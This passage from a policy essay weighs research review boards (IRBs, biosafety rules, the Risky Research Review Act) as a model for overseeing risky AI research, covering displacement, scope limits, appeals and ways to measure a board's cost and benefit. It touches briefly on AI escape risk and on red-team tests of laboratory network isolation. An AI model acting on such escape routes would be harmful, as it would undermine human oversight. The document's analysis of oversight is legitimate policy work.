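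The best-known dispute over the boundary concerns a grant for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that the work fell outside the pause, but required the laboratory to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. The NIH says the project could not have produced the virus that causes COVID-19. The case shows that an official's reading of a vague definition can determine whether a pause applies, but it isn't evidence that the pause pushed research to China.

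The security rules for laboratories that hold anthrax or Ebola provide better data on whether researchers give up. In Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the evidence for abandonment begins with stories: curators destroyed collections of microbes to avoid registering them, and a few prominent scientists announced that they would leave the field. Nobody knows how many collections the rules destroyed. Morse helped lead the committee that designed the original rules, so he had some reason to doubt the complaints, but he also cites a study of publications by Dias and colleagues:

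| Research papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium | 26 | 17 | −35% |

The larger falls for anthrax and Ebola suggest that the rules made research more expensive, although costly animal experiments may explain part of the difference. The total number of papers still rose, and new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola.

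Researchers as a group therefore seem to have paid the extra cost and carried on. They could do so because government funding grew sharply after the attacks of 2001. A review system for AI that brought no new money might drive more people away, especially from universities.

Smaller projects may be easier to discourage. In *Factors Affecting Student Satisfaction With an Undergraduate Research Project*, five students (8%) named ethical approval as an obstacle, and their complaints included being discouraged from collecting original data. The sample is tiny, but the finding is consistent with the Canadian survey in which most researchers said they avoided work with vulnerable groups.

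### When displacement cancels the benefit

Review can make every project it covers safer and still fail to reduce total risk, if it drives enough work elsewhere. Suppose review halves the risk of the work it covers, but 20% of the work moves to places where it is three times as risky as before. If the original total risk was 1, the new total is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0.

More generally, let *r* be the fraction of risk that remains after review, *m* the share of work that moves, and *k* the risk of that work compared with before. The total is (1 − *m*)*r* + *mk*. If *k* is greater than 1, review reduces total risk only when *m* is below (1 − *r*)/(*k* − *r*), the break-even share:

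| Review reduces covered risk by | Risk of work that moves | Total if 20% moves | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unchanged | 0.60 | 100% |
| 50% | 3 times | 1.00 | 20% |
| 50% | 10 times | 2.40 | About 5% |
| 90% | 3 times | 0.68 | About 31% |
| 10% | 3 times | 1.32 | About 5% |

Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to weak, annoying review than to review that prevents a lot of harm. A board that reduces risk by only 10% does more harm than good once about 5% of the work moves to places where it is three times as risky.

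The calculation assumes that the projects that move are as risky as the ones that stay. If the 20% that move carried 40% of the original risk, the total in the first example would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.5. If the projects that move were mostly harmless surveys, the total would be well below 1. The formula also leaves out abandoned work. Risk falls when researchers abandon a dangerous experiment, but it could rise if they abandon a study of how to stop a model from escaping.

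### Which AI research could move

Frontier training is hard to move because it needs huge numbers of advanced chips, a large site and a lot of electricity. A law that covered all large developers would also stop them from avoiding review by using private funding.

Algorithm research is much easier to move. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing researchers had used to develop each of 36 innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. About half would still have been possible under a cap of either eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, or the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations. The American legal threshold is 2.5 million times higher.

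Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at a larger scale. The computing used for a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter that needed almost none. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, making the work harder to move. For now, though, a researcher who disliked a review of new optimisers could do much of her work almost anywhere.

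Fine-tuning is even easier to move when the original model's weights are public. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If these trail closed American models by the six to seven months that ChinaTalk estimated in 2026, people anywhere could download a model with a dangerous ability roughly half a year after that ability first appeared. The delay would be longer if Chinese companies kept their newest models private.

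Invented figures for three kinds of work show how this affects the case for review:

| Work | Review reduces risk by | Share that moves | Risk of work that moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 50% | 2% | 3 times | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuning on BDL-3 data | 80% | 20% | 3 times | 0.76 |
| Algorithm research | 5% | 40% | 1.5 times | 1.17 |

On these assumptions, reviewing algorithm research would increase risk, which is another reason to exempt it. Fine-tuning on hazardous biology is worth reviewing even though researchers can easily move it elsewhere. Regulators can discourage such moves by controlling access to the data, because a biologist who needs a restricted dataset gains little by taking her computer to another country.

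Large developers can still hide work from reviewers without moving it elsewhere. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present a new, more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid certifying it again, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX. The prediction isn't backed by evidence from AI companies, but they do have an incentive to do this. The capability tests in an approval envelope would catch some of these cases, whatever the company called the model.

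### The burden on independent safety research

Review could also delay people trying to make AI safer. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 essay, makes this argument through short stories about a fictional American regulator. In one, the regulator refuses a small team computing power for a harmless interpretability experiment without explanation, while large AI laboratories and defence companies get approval for huge projects because the forms suit their usual requests and they have long relationships with the government.

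In another story, a safety researcher fears that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has found. Her manager tells her to spend her time fixing its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. In a third story, the United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, and within four years the original danger returns in countries that care less about safety.

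The essay presents these stories as archetypes rather than predictions and supports them mostly by analogy, including a reference to IRBs. The first story is the most plausible because an application takes a fixed amount of work regardless of the applicant's size. An application that takes 180 hours would use 5% of a two-person team's working year, but a negligible share of the working year at a company with 2,000 employees.

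Review aimed at large sites would leave small researchers alone. The rules that Lifland and colleagues propose would apply to frontier companies, so a team studying a small model on its own GPUs would need no permission. This is a good reply to the problem in the first story, where the team was in trouble only because the regulator controlled everyone's access to computing.

The reply is less convincing for independent researchers who need to study frontier models. They depend on companies for access, and a company under review might refuse them to avoid extra paperwork or the risk of an embarrassing finding. The law should therefore let companies give outside safety researchers access without separate approval, provided the researchers work within the company's existing security limits.

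A law's scope can also grow after it passes. In a discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe*, one commenter argued that regulation often goes wrong but that a world without it would be even more dangerous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that supporters had not thought much about how regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over their regulator, might increase the danger. Both could be right, which is a good reason to write the exemption for small researchers into the law rather than leave it to the regulator.

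### Whether domestic limits help rivals

Politicians and lobbyists often apply the displacement argument to whole countries, warning that strict American rules would give China the lead in AI. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to win through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that safety laws cost too little to matter. It puts America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold and estimates that laws like California's SB 53 add around 1% to the cost of training a model. Outside audits and location checks for chips might add another 1%. Together these would reduce the advantage to about 9.8-fold, while selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold. Security rules might help America by making its models harder to steal. The essay accepts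 that other AI rules, such as Colorado's requirements for businesses that use AI to make decisions, could do more damage by burdening small firms.

The comparison with chip sales is useful, but the 1% estimate comes partly from informal conversations with people at AI companies, and it covers laws that mostly require disclosure. Prior approval adds delay as well as expense. ChinaTalk estimates the gap at about 195 days. If a company could do nothing useful during a 60-day review while its rivals kept their pace, it would lose almost a third of that lead, and four such reviews in a row would eliminate it. In practice the company could do other research while it waited, so the loss should be smaller.

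Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Anthropic also thinks copying matters a great deal. It says stopping distillation and the evasion of chip export controls could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, though it has a commercial interest in preventing rivals from copying its models.

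Suppose half of Chinese progress depends on copying new American work. If that half stopped at once, a 60-day American delay would shrink the American lead by only 30 days. But a Chinese developer six months behind would still have plenty of existing American work to learn from, so a short delay might hardly slow it at all. The argument that an American slowdown also slows China is stronger when the slowdown lasts a year or more.

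Competition is therefore a good reason to keep reviews short and limit them to a few dangerous projects. It is a weaker reason to skip them, because an American company could also cause a catastrophe by rushing. Lifland and colleagues hope that domestic limits will lead to an international agreement. A rival could then gain from American delays only by secretly breaking the same limits. Hiding a violation would be difficult at a large training site but easy for a few researchers with eight chips.

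## Writing limits on scope into law

A law that at first covers only a few dangerous projects may later expand to cover more. Reviewers take the blame for harm but not for delay, and administrators find review boards useful for other purposes. Legislators can resist these pressures with specific clauses that limit the law's scope, ideally from the start, before anyone's job depends on a wider scope.

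The US Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a current bill on dangerous biology, has few such clauses. It would create a nine-member Life Sciences Research Security Board. Federal agencies would need the board's approval to fund high-risk research, such as experiments that make a dangerous virus more transmissible. A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The last action BillTrack50 lists is the bill's placement on the Senate's calendar that September. The full Senate had not voted on it by June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*.

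| Clause | Growth it prevents | In the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of covered work | Review of projects because they are new or unpopular | No, the board can add to the list |
| List of matters the board may not consider | Use of review to manage publicity or lawsuits | No |
| Sunset date | Powers that outlive their purpose | No, only the funding authority ends |
| Burden of proof on the board | Objections that cost the reviewer nothing | No |
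| Written reasons | Vague demands and inconsistent decisions | Not for applicants |
| Appeal to another body | Boards that decide how far their own powers reach | No |
| Ban on local additions | Universities that extend the rules to other work | No |
| Fixed budget | Growth in staff | Partly |
| Duty to report numbers reviewed and refused | Delays and refusals that nobody sees | Partly |

### Who decides what the law covers

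The bill lists thirteen worrying kinds of research, such as work that makes a pathogen more virulent or harder to detect. Five of the nine board members could add "any other category of life sciences research" by publishing it in the Federal Register. Research in a new category would count as high-risk only if it involved a "high-consequence pathogen", but five members could also add to the pathogens that qualify.

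The board could stop a project temporarily without those votes. It could choose to review any proposed federal award for life sciences research, and the agency could not pay until the board had decided. The bill's definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics, so this power would cover a university's grant to train a protein-folding model. The board would have no power over an AI company that used its own money. In a dispute over whether the law covers a project, the board would have "final and ultimate authority".

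Harmless projects would also create paperwork. Every applicant for federal life sciences money would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the work was high-risk, and agencies would have to notify the board of each planned award at least 30 days ahead. Nervous officials would probably refer any doubtful project to the board, because an agency employee who knowingly broke the rules for checking these statements would permanently lose any security clearance, while nobody would face a penalty for referring a harmless project.

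Some flexibility is reasonable, because a list of viruses written in 2011 could not have named the MERS virus, which scientists identified in 2012. But the bill's general definition of dangerous pathogens already covers any that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease. The bill also lists the whole group of viruses related to SARS instead of naming each one. A new pandemic virus would therefore fall under the law without a vote, and the power to add pathogens would matter mainly for less obvious dangers.

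A law on AI research could list a few triggers, such as training on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data, and exempt all other research. The list should not end with a phrase like "and other high-risk research", because a board could use those words to review almost anything.

### Limits on the board's decisions

The bill would require the board to weigh eleven factors, including whether researchers would do the work abroad and whether a safer procedure could bring the same benefits, but it would not stop the board from considering others. An AI law could not simply copy the Common Rule's bar on considering long-range effects, because misuse by other people is a large part of the danger. It could instead stop reviewers from considering bad publicity, the institution's legal liability, or research methods that have no bearing on safety.

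#### Burden of proof

Putting the burden of proof on the board would make it harder to object to projects, but the standard of proof also matters. Suppose a board could refuse a project only by proving that the chance of harm exceeded 50%. That threshold would be about 100,000 times too high for the catastrophic-risk project in the earlier incentive model, which society should stop once the chance of harm exceeds about 0.0005%.

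The burden of proof should therefore depend on the question. The board should have to prove that a project is on the closed list. If the project is a frontier agent that trains its successor, the developer should have to show that the safeguards work, since the developer has most of the evidence. For fine-tuning on BDL-1 data, the specialist should have to identify a fault in the researcher's plan.

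#### Reasons and appeals

Under the bill, the board would send its decision to the agency, which could ask for a meeting. Nobody would have to explain a refusal to the researcher. She might be able to sue under general administrative law, but a lawsuit could easily outlast her grant.

An AI board should have to name the listed hazard, explain how the project could cause it, and describe what change would satisfy the board. The researcher could then appeal the question of whether the law covers her work to an administrative judge, who has no stake in the board's size. Technical disputes would need a second team of specialists.

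Applicants appeal refusals, but hardly anyone appeals an approval. This imbalance is useful for ordinary research, where boards tend to be too strict. For the most dangerous projects, a technical assessor who disagrees with an approval should also be able to appeal it.

#### Local additions

The National Academies committee found that states and universities also create unnecessary work by going beyond federal requirements. Federal agencies can also add requirements informally. The Energy and Defense departments issued some research-security criteria as internal policies, which avoided the White House's usual review of regulations. A ban on additions should therefore cover guidance, forms and grant conditions as well as formal rules. A university could still turn down a project for ordinary reasons, such as lacking a secure laboratory.

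#### Money, reports and expiry

The bill would authorise $30 million a year for the board and let it hire up to 25 people besides its members. That is nearly $900,000 for each member and employee, so the board could still hire many contractors after reaching the staff limit. Each agency would also have to assign at least one full-time employee to help.

A fixed budget does not narrow a board's powers. Suppose agencies notified the board of 15,000 awards a year, and 25 employees each had 1,500 hours for the work. They could spend at most two and a half hours on each award, on average. If the board missed its 120-day deadline for reviewing a high-risk project, the agency still could not fund the work, so an overworked board could delay research indefinitely without refusing it. Only emergency research could get temporary funding, after 15 days.

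The board would also have to publish a yearly report of its findings and decision on each high-risk project. The first report would be due 360 days after the board set up an advisory panel, but the bill makes that panel optional, so a board without one could argue that it never owed a report. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by setting a fixed date. The report should also include projects that applicants changed or withdrew, since a board can discourage research without formally refusing it.

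The bill would authorise funding only until 2035, but the board's powers would have no end date. Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisation expires. A real sunset clause would end the board's power to stop research unless Congress voted to renew it.

### The Research Policy Board

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act ordered the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set up a Research Policy Board within a year. The board, made up of officials and representatives of universities and other nonprofits, would have recommended ways to simplify federal research rules. In April 2017 groups representing more than 200 research universities asked OMB to start quickly (AAU, *Associations Send Letter to OMB Director on Research Policy Board Mandate*, 2017), but OMB never created the board.

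According to GAO's *Federal Research Grants* (2021), OMB gave two reasons: the board would have to discuss indirect costs, and budget law might prevent the health department from taking part because it barred changes to how the department paid those costs. The department replied that its officials could join because the board would only give advice, and GAO saw no reason to disagree with the department. OMB had also complained that it had no money for the board, but Congress then let the National Institutes of Health pay for it, and OMB accepted in 2020 that the funds were sufficient.

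The board's legal authority ended on 30 September 2021. Good Science Project's *Mystery Language in the Federal Budget* points out that Congress kept permitting the NIH to spend money on the board after that. When GAO last reported on OMB's progress, in March 2025, OMB had still done nothing. In early 2026 Congress revived the board's authority, but only until the end of that September.

The sunset clause in this case removed the safeguard and left the research rules in force. The National Academies committee lists trying the board again as an option, but warns that OMB might again fail to follow through. It also suggests a permanent career official at OMB. Creating that post would not require an act of Congress, but the official would depend on agencies' willingness to cooperate.

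A better law would give officials a reason to create the safeguard. For example, an AI review board might have no power to refuse projects until its appeals body had members and was hearing cases. But a government opposed to all review could then keep the board powerless by leaving the appeals body empty. To prevent this, Congress could let a court appoint temporary members if the government missed a deadline for filling the seats.

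### Keeping a closed list up to date

A closed list can quickly become outdated in AI. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. At a five-month rate, capabilities would grow about fivefold in a year and 28-fold during a two-year Congress. Legislators could easily miss the next hazard, and they have several ways to update a list:

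| Method | Time to cover a new hazard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature amends the law | Often years | Harm may come first |
| The board votes to add a category | Days | Little stops the list from growing |
| The board adopts additions to another agency's list | Weeks or months | It may never adopt the removals |
| The board makes a temporary addition | Days | Legislators may neglect it or extend it out of habit |
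| The regulator reviews thresholds yearly | Up to a year | It cannot add a new kind of hazard |

The Risky Research Review Act would also start from another agency's list, the government's list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that already have special security rules. If the government added an agent, the board would have 15 days after learning of it to vote on adding it to its own list. The bill has no matching procedure for removals, so an agent that officials no longer considered a serious threat could stay on the board's list.

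#### Temporary additions

American drug law shows how temporary additions work. The Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new drug for up to two years, with a possible one-year extension, while officials consider a permanent ban. In February 2018 it used this power to ban a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban several times, then made it permanent in July 2025.

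That may have been the right decision, but it shows that a rule with an expiry date won't necessarily expire. Few politicians want to be the one who let a ban on a deadly drug lapse. The repeated votes did at least keep the issue before Congress, and the final law also made it easier for scientists to get permission to study these drugs.

The opposite problem is that a busy Congress, given only six months to confirm a new AI hazard, might let the addition lapse without considering the evidence. Allowing 18 months and guaranteeing a vote would be safer. To add a hazard, the board should have to publish a precise definition and its evidence, and seven of its nine members should have to agree. It should need new evidence to renew an addition that Congress had rejected. Removing a category should take only a simple majority, so that categories are easier to remove than to add.

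#### Yearly thresholds

Yearly reviews work better for updating numerical thresholds than for dealing with new kinds of danger. In merger control, the FTC adjusts its notification thresholds each year in line with the size of the economy. The basic threshold had risen from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025, without anyone having to campaign for a looser rule.

AI has no equally obvious formula. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. Congress could let the threshold rise by a set amount each year unless the regulator showed that models below the new level were dangerous. Separate filters for capability and hazardous data would still catch some smaller projects.

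### Testing a proposal against five criteria

Fist and colleagues offer five criteria for identifying AI policies that should be worth adopting despite uncertainty about the risks of automated research. ARI's plan to have federal examiners oversee frontier developers is a useful test of these criteria because it would give the government substantial new powers.

| Criterion | ARI's plan |
|---|---|
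| Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Partly meets it: few companies qualify, but "harmful manipulation" is broad |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Probably meets it: smaller developers have no new duties |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves safe | Probably meets it: tests for biological and cyber risks would still be useful |
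| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Meets it among large American developers, less clearly abroad |
| Avoid a new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse | Doubtful |

The last criterion is the hardest to judge because it requires predicting how future officials will act. The court check on emergency halts and the nine-year expiry date would restrain them, but the scope would probably widen before then because the plan makes areas of risk easier to add than to remove. The White House's informal restrictions on new models in 2026 make misuse easier to imagine.

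The plan would improve considerably if Congress made new areas of risk temporary until it confirmed them, and replaced "harmful manipulation" with a narrow definition of large, covert influence operations.

The Frontier Act's reporting duties would be harder to misuse because officials could not use them to stop a project, though they could still abuse the power to demand information. As Fist and colleagues describe the bill, developers would have to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

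The five criteria don't cover how a policy might change after it passes. A narrow law could meet all of them on its first day and fail several after five years of additions. Congress should therefore apply them again whenever it votes on renewing the law or confirming a new hazard.

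## Measuring the burden and the protection

Before legislators vote on whether to renew a review board's powers, they need to know what the board has cost and what it has prevented. Arguments about IRBs often run several quantities together, though each needs its own evidence:

| Quantity | Possible measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | Time logs from researchers and reviewers | People include work they would have done anyway |
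| Calendar delay | Days from submission to decision | Researchers may do other work while they wait |
| Projects altered or abandoned | Comparison of first drafts with final plans | Nobody records ideas that researchers never submit |
| Harms prevented | Hazards that reviewers find and researchers fix | The harm might never have happened |
| Trust gained | Surveys of participants and the public | People may trust a useless board |

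The time researchers spend on an application and the time they wait for an answer can burden them very differently. Suppose a biologist spends six hours on an application and waits 60 days for an answer. If she has other experiments to run, the burden is little more than the six hours of work, but if her only assistant's contract ends during the wait, she may lose the project.

The last three quantities are hard to observe because they depend on what would have happened without the review. Trust may also be undeserved. When GAO investigators obtained a federal assurance for their fictitious company, OHRP's director acknowledged that an assurance can make a company more credible, though his department did not check the facts in the application.

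Refusals should be easy to count, but few boards seem to try. Simon Whitney, a critic of IRBs, wrote in a comment on Scott Alexander's blog that there is no national database of refused studies. He said he knows of no board that tracks its refusals or has let outsiders check whether its scientific suggestions helped.

Even a full count would not show whether the refusals were right. In *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, the bioethicist David Hunter (2015) describes an international study whose researchers complained that a committee in New Zealand was overzealous. He points out that the same facts would be consistent with the New Zealand committee being the only one to notice the risks.

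### Hours and days

The best-known figure on researchers' workload comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, the group that tested the exemption wizard. Its surveys suggest that the typical academic researcher spends more than 40% of research time on administrative and regulatory matters, according to the National Academies. The partnership asks lead researchers on federal grants to estimate how they divide their time, and about 11,000 replied in 2018. They relied on memory, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer.

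The 40% also includes writing grant proposals, filing progress reports and managing budgets. If ethics review makes up a tenth of that, or 4% of research time, halving it would reduce the total from 40% to 38%. The survey is decent evidence that researchers do too much administration, but it doesn't show how much of that work comes from IRBs.

Estimates for a single rule are more useful. Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research funding estimate that a year of compliance with research security disclosure rules costs $444,008 on average. An AI review system should also have its own cost estimate, so that nobody can blame it for the cost of grant reports or hide its cost in theirs.

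Delay is easier to measure because offices record dates. Hunter reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in ethics review in 2012. Committees had them for 45 of those days and researchers for the other 32, presumably to make changes. A deadline for committees would not shorten the researchers' 32 days, but fewer requests for changes might.

Silberman and Kahn reviewed the research in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*. They concluded that the burden was real but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or guide reform. The one exception was multi-centre research, where they found that repeated local reviews were likely to be burdensome.

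### Lives lost to delay

In 2011 Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider proposed a way to convert delay into deaths. Their example was ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for people having heart attacks. American hospitals enrolled patients more slowly than British ones, and Whitney and Schneider attributed the difference to America's requirement for full informed consent, which Britain did not then have. Hunter sets out their calculation:

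19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

Uptake is the share of patients who would get the treatment. The rounded inputs give nearly 6,600 deaths. Each month of delay accounts for about 817 deaths, so the total depends heavily on how much of the delay one attributes to the rules. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 for the same trial.

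Hunter's first objection is that the eight months came largely from asking patients for consent, which researchers ought to do whether or not a board makes them. This is a strong objection to using ISIS-2 to measure the burden boards impose, but it is weaker where a board insists on a consent form so long that it slows enrolment without informing anyone.

He also objects that ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and delaying them causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that a very effective treatment would make the death toll from delay look higher. Hunter calculates that New South Wales's 77 days would mean 2,087 deaths under their formula. If one trial in 20 had a benefit as large as ISIS-2's and the others had none, the average would be about 104 deaths a trial, which is far lower but still substantial.

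Finally, Hunter argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so review hardly changes the total amount of research or the number of lives it saves. He is probably right about the amount of research, but the results still arrive later. Suppose a group discovers one treatment a year, and each saves 100 lives a month once doctors adopt it. If review delays every project by two months, the group still makes one discovery a year, but each comes too late to save 200 people.

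Delaying medical research can therefore cause deaths, and ISIS-2 shows that there could be many when the disease is common. But nobody has a comparable figure for the deaths that IRBs prevent, so counting the deaths from delay is not enough to determine whether IRBs do more harm than good.

### Evidence that boards protect people

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reported that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well the boards protect research subjects. Four literature reviews had found no validated measure of that protection. Sponsors, institutions and researchers also protect subjects, so a board's own contribution is hard to isolate.

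While revising the Common Rule, federal departments considered a national database of adverse events, which officials thought might allow comparisons between boards. The departments dropped the idea after commenters questioned whether the data would be valid. A simple count of adverse events would make a board that reviews cancer trials look worse than one that reviews surveys.

The two agencies inspect boards for compliance instead, and OHRP inspects fewer than 1% of its boards each year. In the FDA's warning letters, the most common problems were inadequate meeting minutes and missing written procedures. A board could correct both without getting better at recognising a dangerous study.

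The results also depend on what inspectors count. OHRP found at least one violation by the board in 52% of its routine inspections between 2010 and 2021, while the FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of its own. Neither figure measures the share of boards that fail to protect people.

Even the number of studies under review is uncertain. GAO found 96 organisations that had reported the same total for each of their boards. One organisation with eight boards had entered its combined total for each, so the federal register showed eight times its real number.

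GAO recommended that the health department bring experts together to examine measures such as peer audits and mock applications. The department held several meetings, and its advisory committee called for grants to study the question. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although the department has adopted no new measure. The department's inspector general had asked for similar discussions in 1998.

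Hunter cites some indirect evidence of benefit, a study of committees' decision letters from which readers can infer what harms the committees were trying to prevent. Most of these harms were fairly minor, and preventing them counts as a benefit only if the committees judged the risks correctly. Boards may well prevent serious harm too, but nobody can say how much, even after fifty years.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

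Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is unusual because its founders tried to evaluate it from the start. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe its first year. The board got its power from a funding programme at a large AI institute in the university, which would not release a grant until the applicants had completed the review. The process has five steps:

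1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explains how the project's design will reduce them.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
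4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must respond.
5. The chairs work with those researchers by email or in meetings, then make a recommendation. The programme keeps the final decision.

At first, many researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the board began asking for specific measures to reduce each risk.

In its first year the board reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total. Three of the seed projects needed more than one round. The board eventually supported all 41, though at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

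One of the large projects was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether a system designed to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity.

Another team was working on noninvasive ways to detect stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance, but said only that it would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features that would reduce the risk, and the team eventually agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That promise is weaker than a commitment to build in such features, because an employer who wants to spy on staff can ignore the explanation.

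#### What researchers said changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and got answers from 23 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67% reported an influence, but that was only four of six people.

Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to affect later work. One said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

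These self-reports have limits, some of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. They had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few people had applied for the grant partly because it included a review. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects whose researchers didn't respond, the 58% would fall to about 38%. Some respondents may also have held back criticism of colleagues who could review their next proposal.

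More importantly, a changed design may not be safer. Most respondents (73%) thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, but a team could achieve that through more careful wording alone. The study did not follow the projects to see whether researchers kept their promises, although the board was arranging to ask for yearly updates.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest checking whether different panellists would give the same proposal similar feedback. A randomised trial would be more informative. The board could give feedback to a random half of the lower-risk projects, then ask experts who didn't know which projects had received it to rate all the final designs. The panel found new risks in 26 of the 35 seed proposals, so there would be plenty of feedback to test.

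The review is a good model for grants whose main dangers are social. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because professors reading a short statement could not have found a fault in a laboratory's network.

### Why a record without catastrophes proves little

A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a board for catastrophic-risk work was effective. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year without a board and 0.5% with a good one. Ten years would then pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time with no board and 95% of the time with a good one.

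Someone who initially thought the board was 50% likely to be good should therefore raise that estimate to only about 51% after ten quiet years. Those years would rule out only an annual risk above roughly 26%, by the same arithmetic as for a clean audit sample.

A single catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but not conclusive, since catastrophes would occur in about 5% of decades even under the good board in this example. Near misses are more common and so more informative. However, a new board may also make laboratories report more of them. If reported escapes rise from three to nine after the board starts work, there could be more escapes, or laboratories could be reporting a larger share of them.

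### A measurement plan for an AI board

An AI board should therefore measure events that happen often enough to be counted, and choose the measures before anyone has an interest in the results.

#### A baseline and a staggered start

For a year before the board begins, an independent team should record how long projects take, how many projects researchers abandon, and how often safeguards fail. To test safeguards, the team could, for example, try to break out of the isolated networks at a sample of laboratories. Without this baseline, people could credit or blame the board for trends that had already begun, as with the missing consent forms in Tsan's study of veterans' hospitals.

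The board could then start at different times in different places. Suppose 24 university laboratories fine-tune models on BDL-1 data, the mildest restricted category. A lottery could assign eight to begin expedited review in January, eight in July and eight the following January. In the first six months, the team would compare the first eight with the other 16:

| | Faults per 100 checks before | Faults per 100 checks after | Change |
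|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories under review | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Laboratories still waiting | 12 | 10 | −2 |

The team could attribute about four of the six fewer faults to the review, because the other two would have disappeared without it. The team should also check whether researchers had moved projects to laboratories still waiting for the review to begin.

A staggered start would be wrong for the most dangerous tier. There are too few frontier developers for a reliable comparison, and leaving some without review for the sake of an experiment could be reckless. Those developers should all start review at the same time, and the board should rely more on test applications.

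#### Test applications with known hazards

A tester can send reviewers a realistic application with a hidden fault and see whether they find it. GAO did this in 2009 with its fictitious medical device. Its investigators copied features from the FDA's examples of high-risk devices and falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the product. The board that approved the study never checked the claim, which a search of the FDA's online database would have contradicted. Another board asked for the results of the animal tests that the application mentioned.

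GAO tested only three boards, and it chose ones with light paperwork, so its test cannot show how often boards fail. An AI board could get a usable error rate from 40 tests a year, 20 with a known hazard and 20 that are harmless but look unusual. The harmless ones are essential because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Complete applications would take too much time. At 150 hours each, 40 of them would use 6,000 of the 7,500 hours in the earlier example of a review office. The tester could instead imitate short requests to amend an approved program, such as a plan to add a backup server that turns out to have an internet connection. At 15 hours each, 40 requests would take 600 hours, or 8% of the total.

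A few people at a real laboratory would have to cooperate so that reviewers could ask questions and get believable answers. The tester would withdraw each application as soon as the reviewers decided, before anyone could act on it. The hazards should already be familiar to specialists, so that a leaked test would not teach anyone something dangerous. A good score would therefore not prove that reviewers could recognise a new kind of hazard.

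#### The share of hours spent on dangerous work

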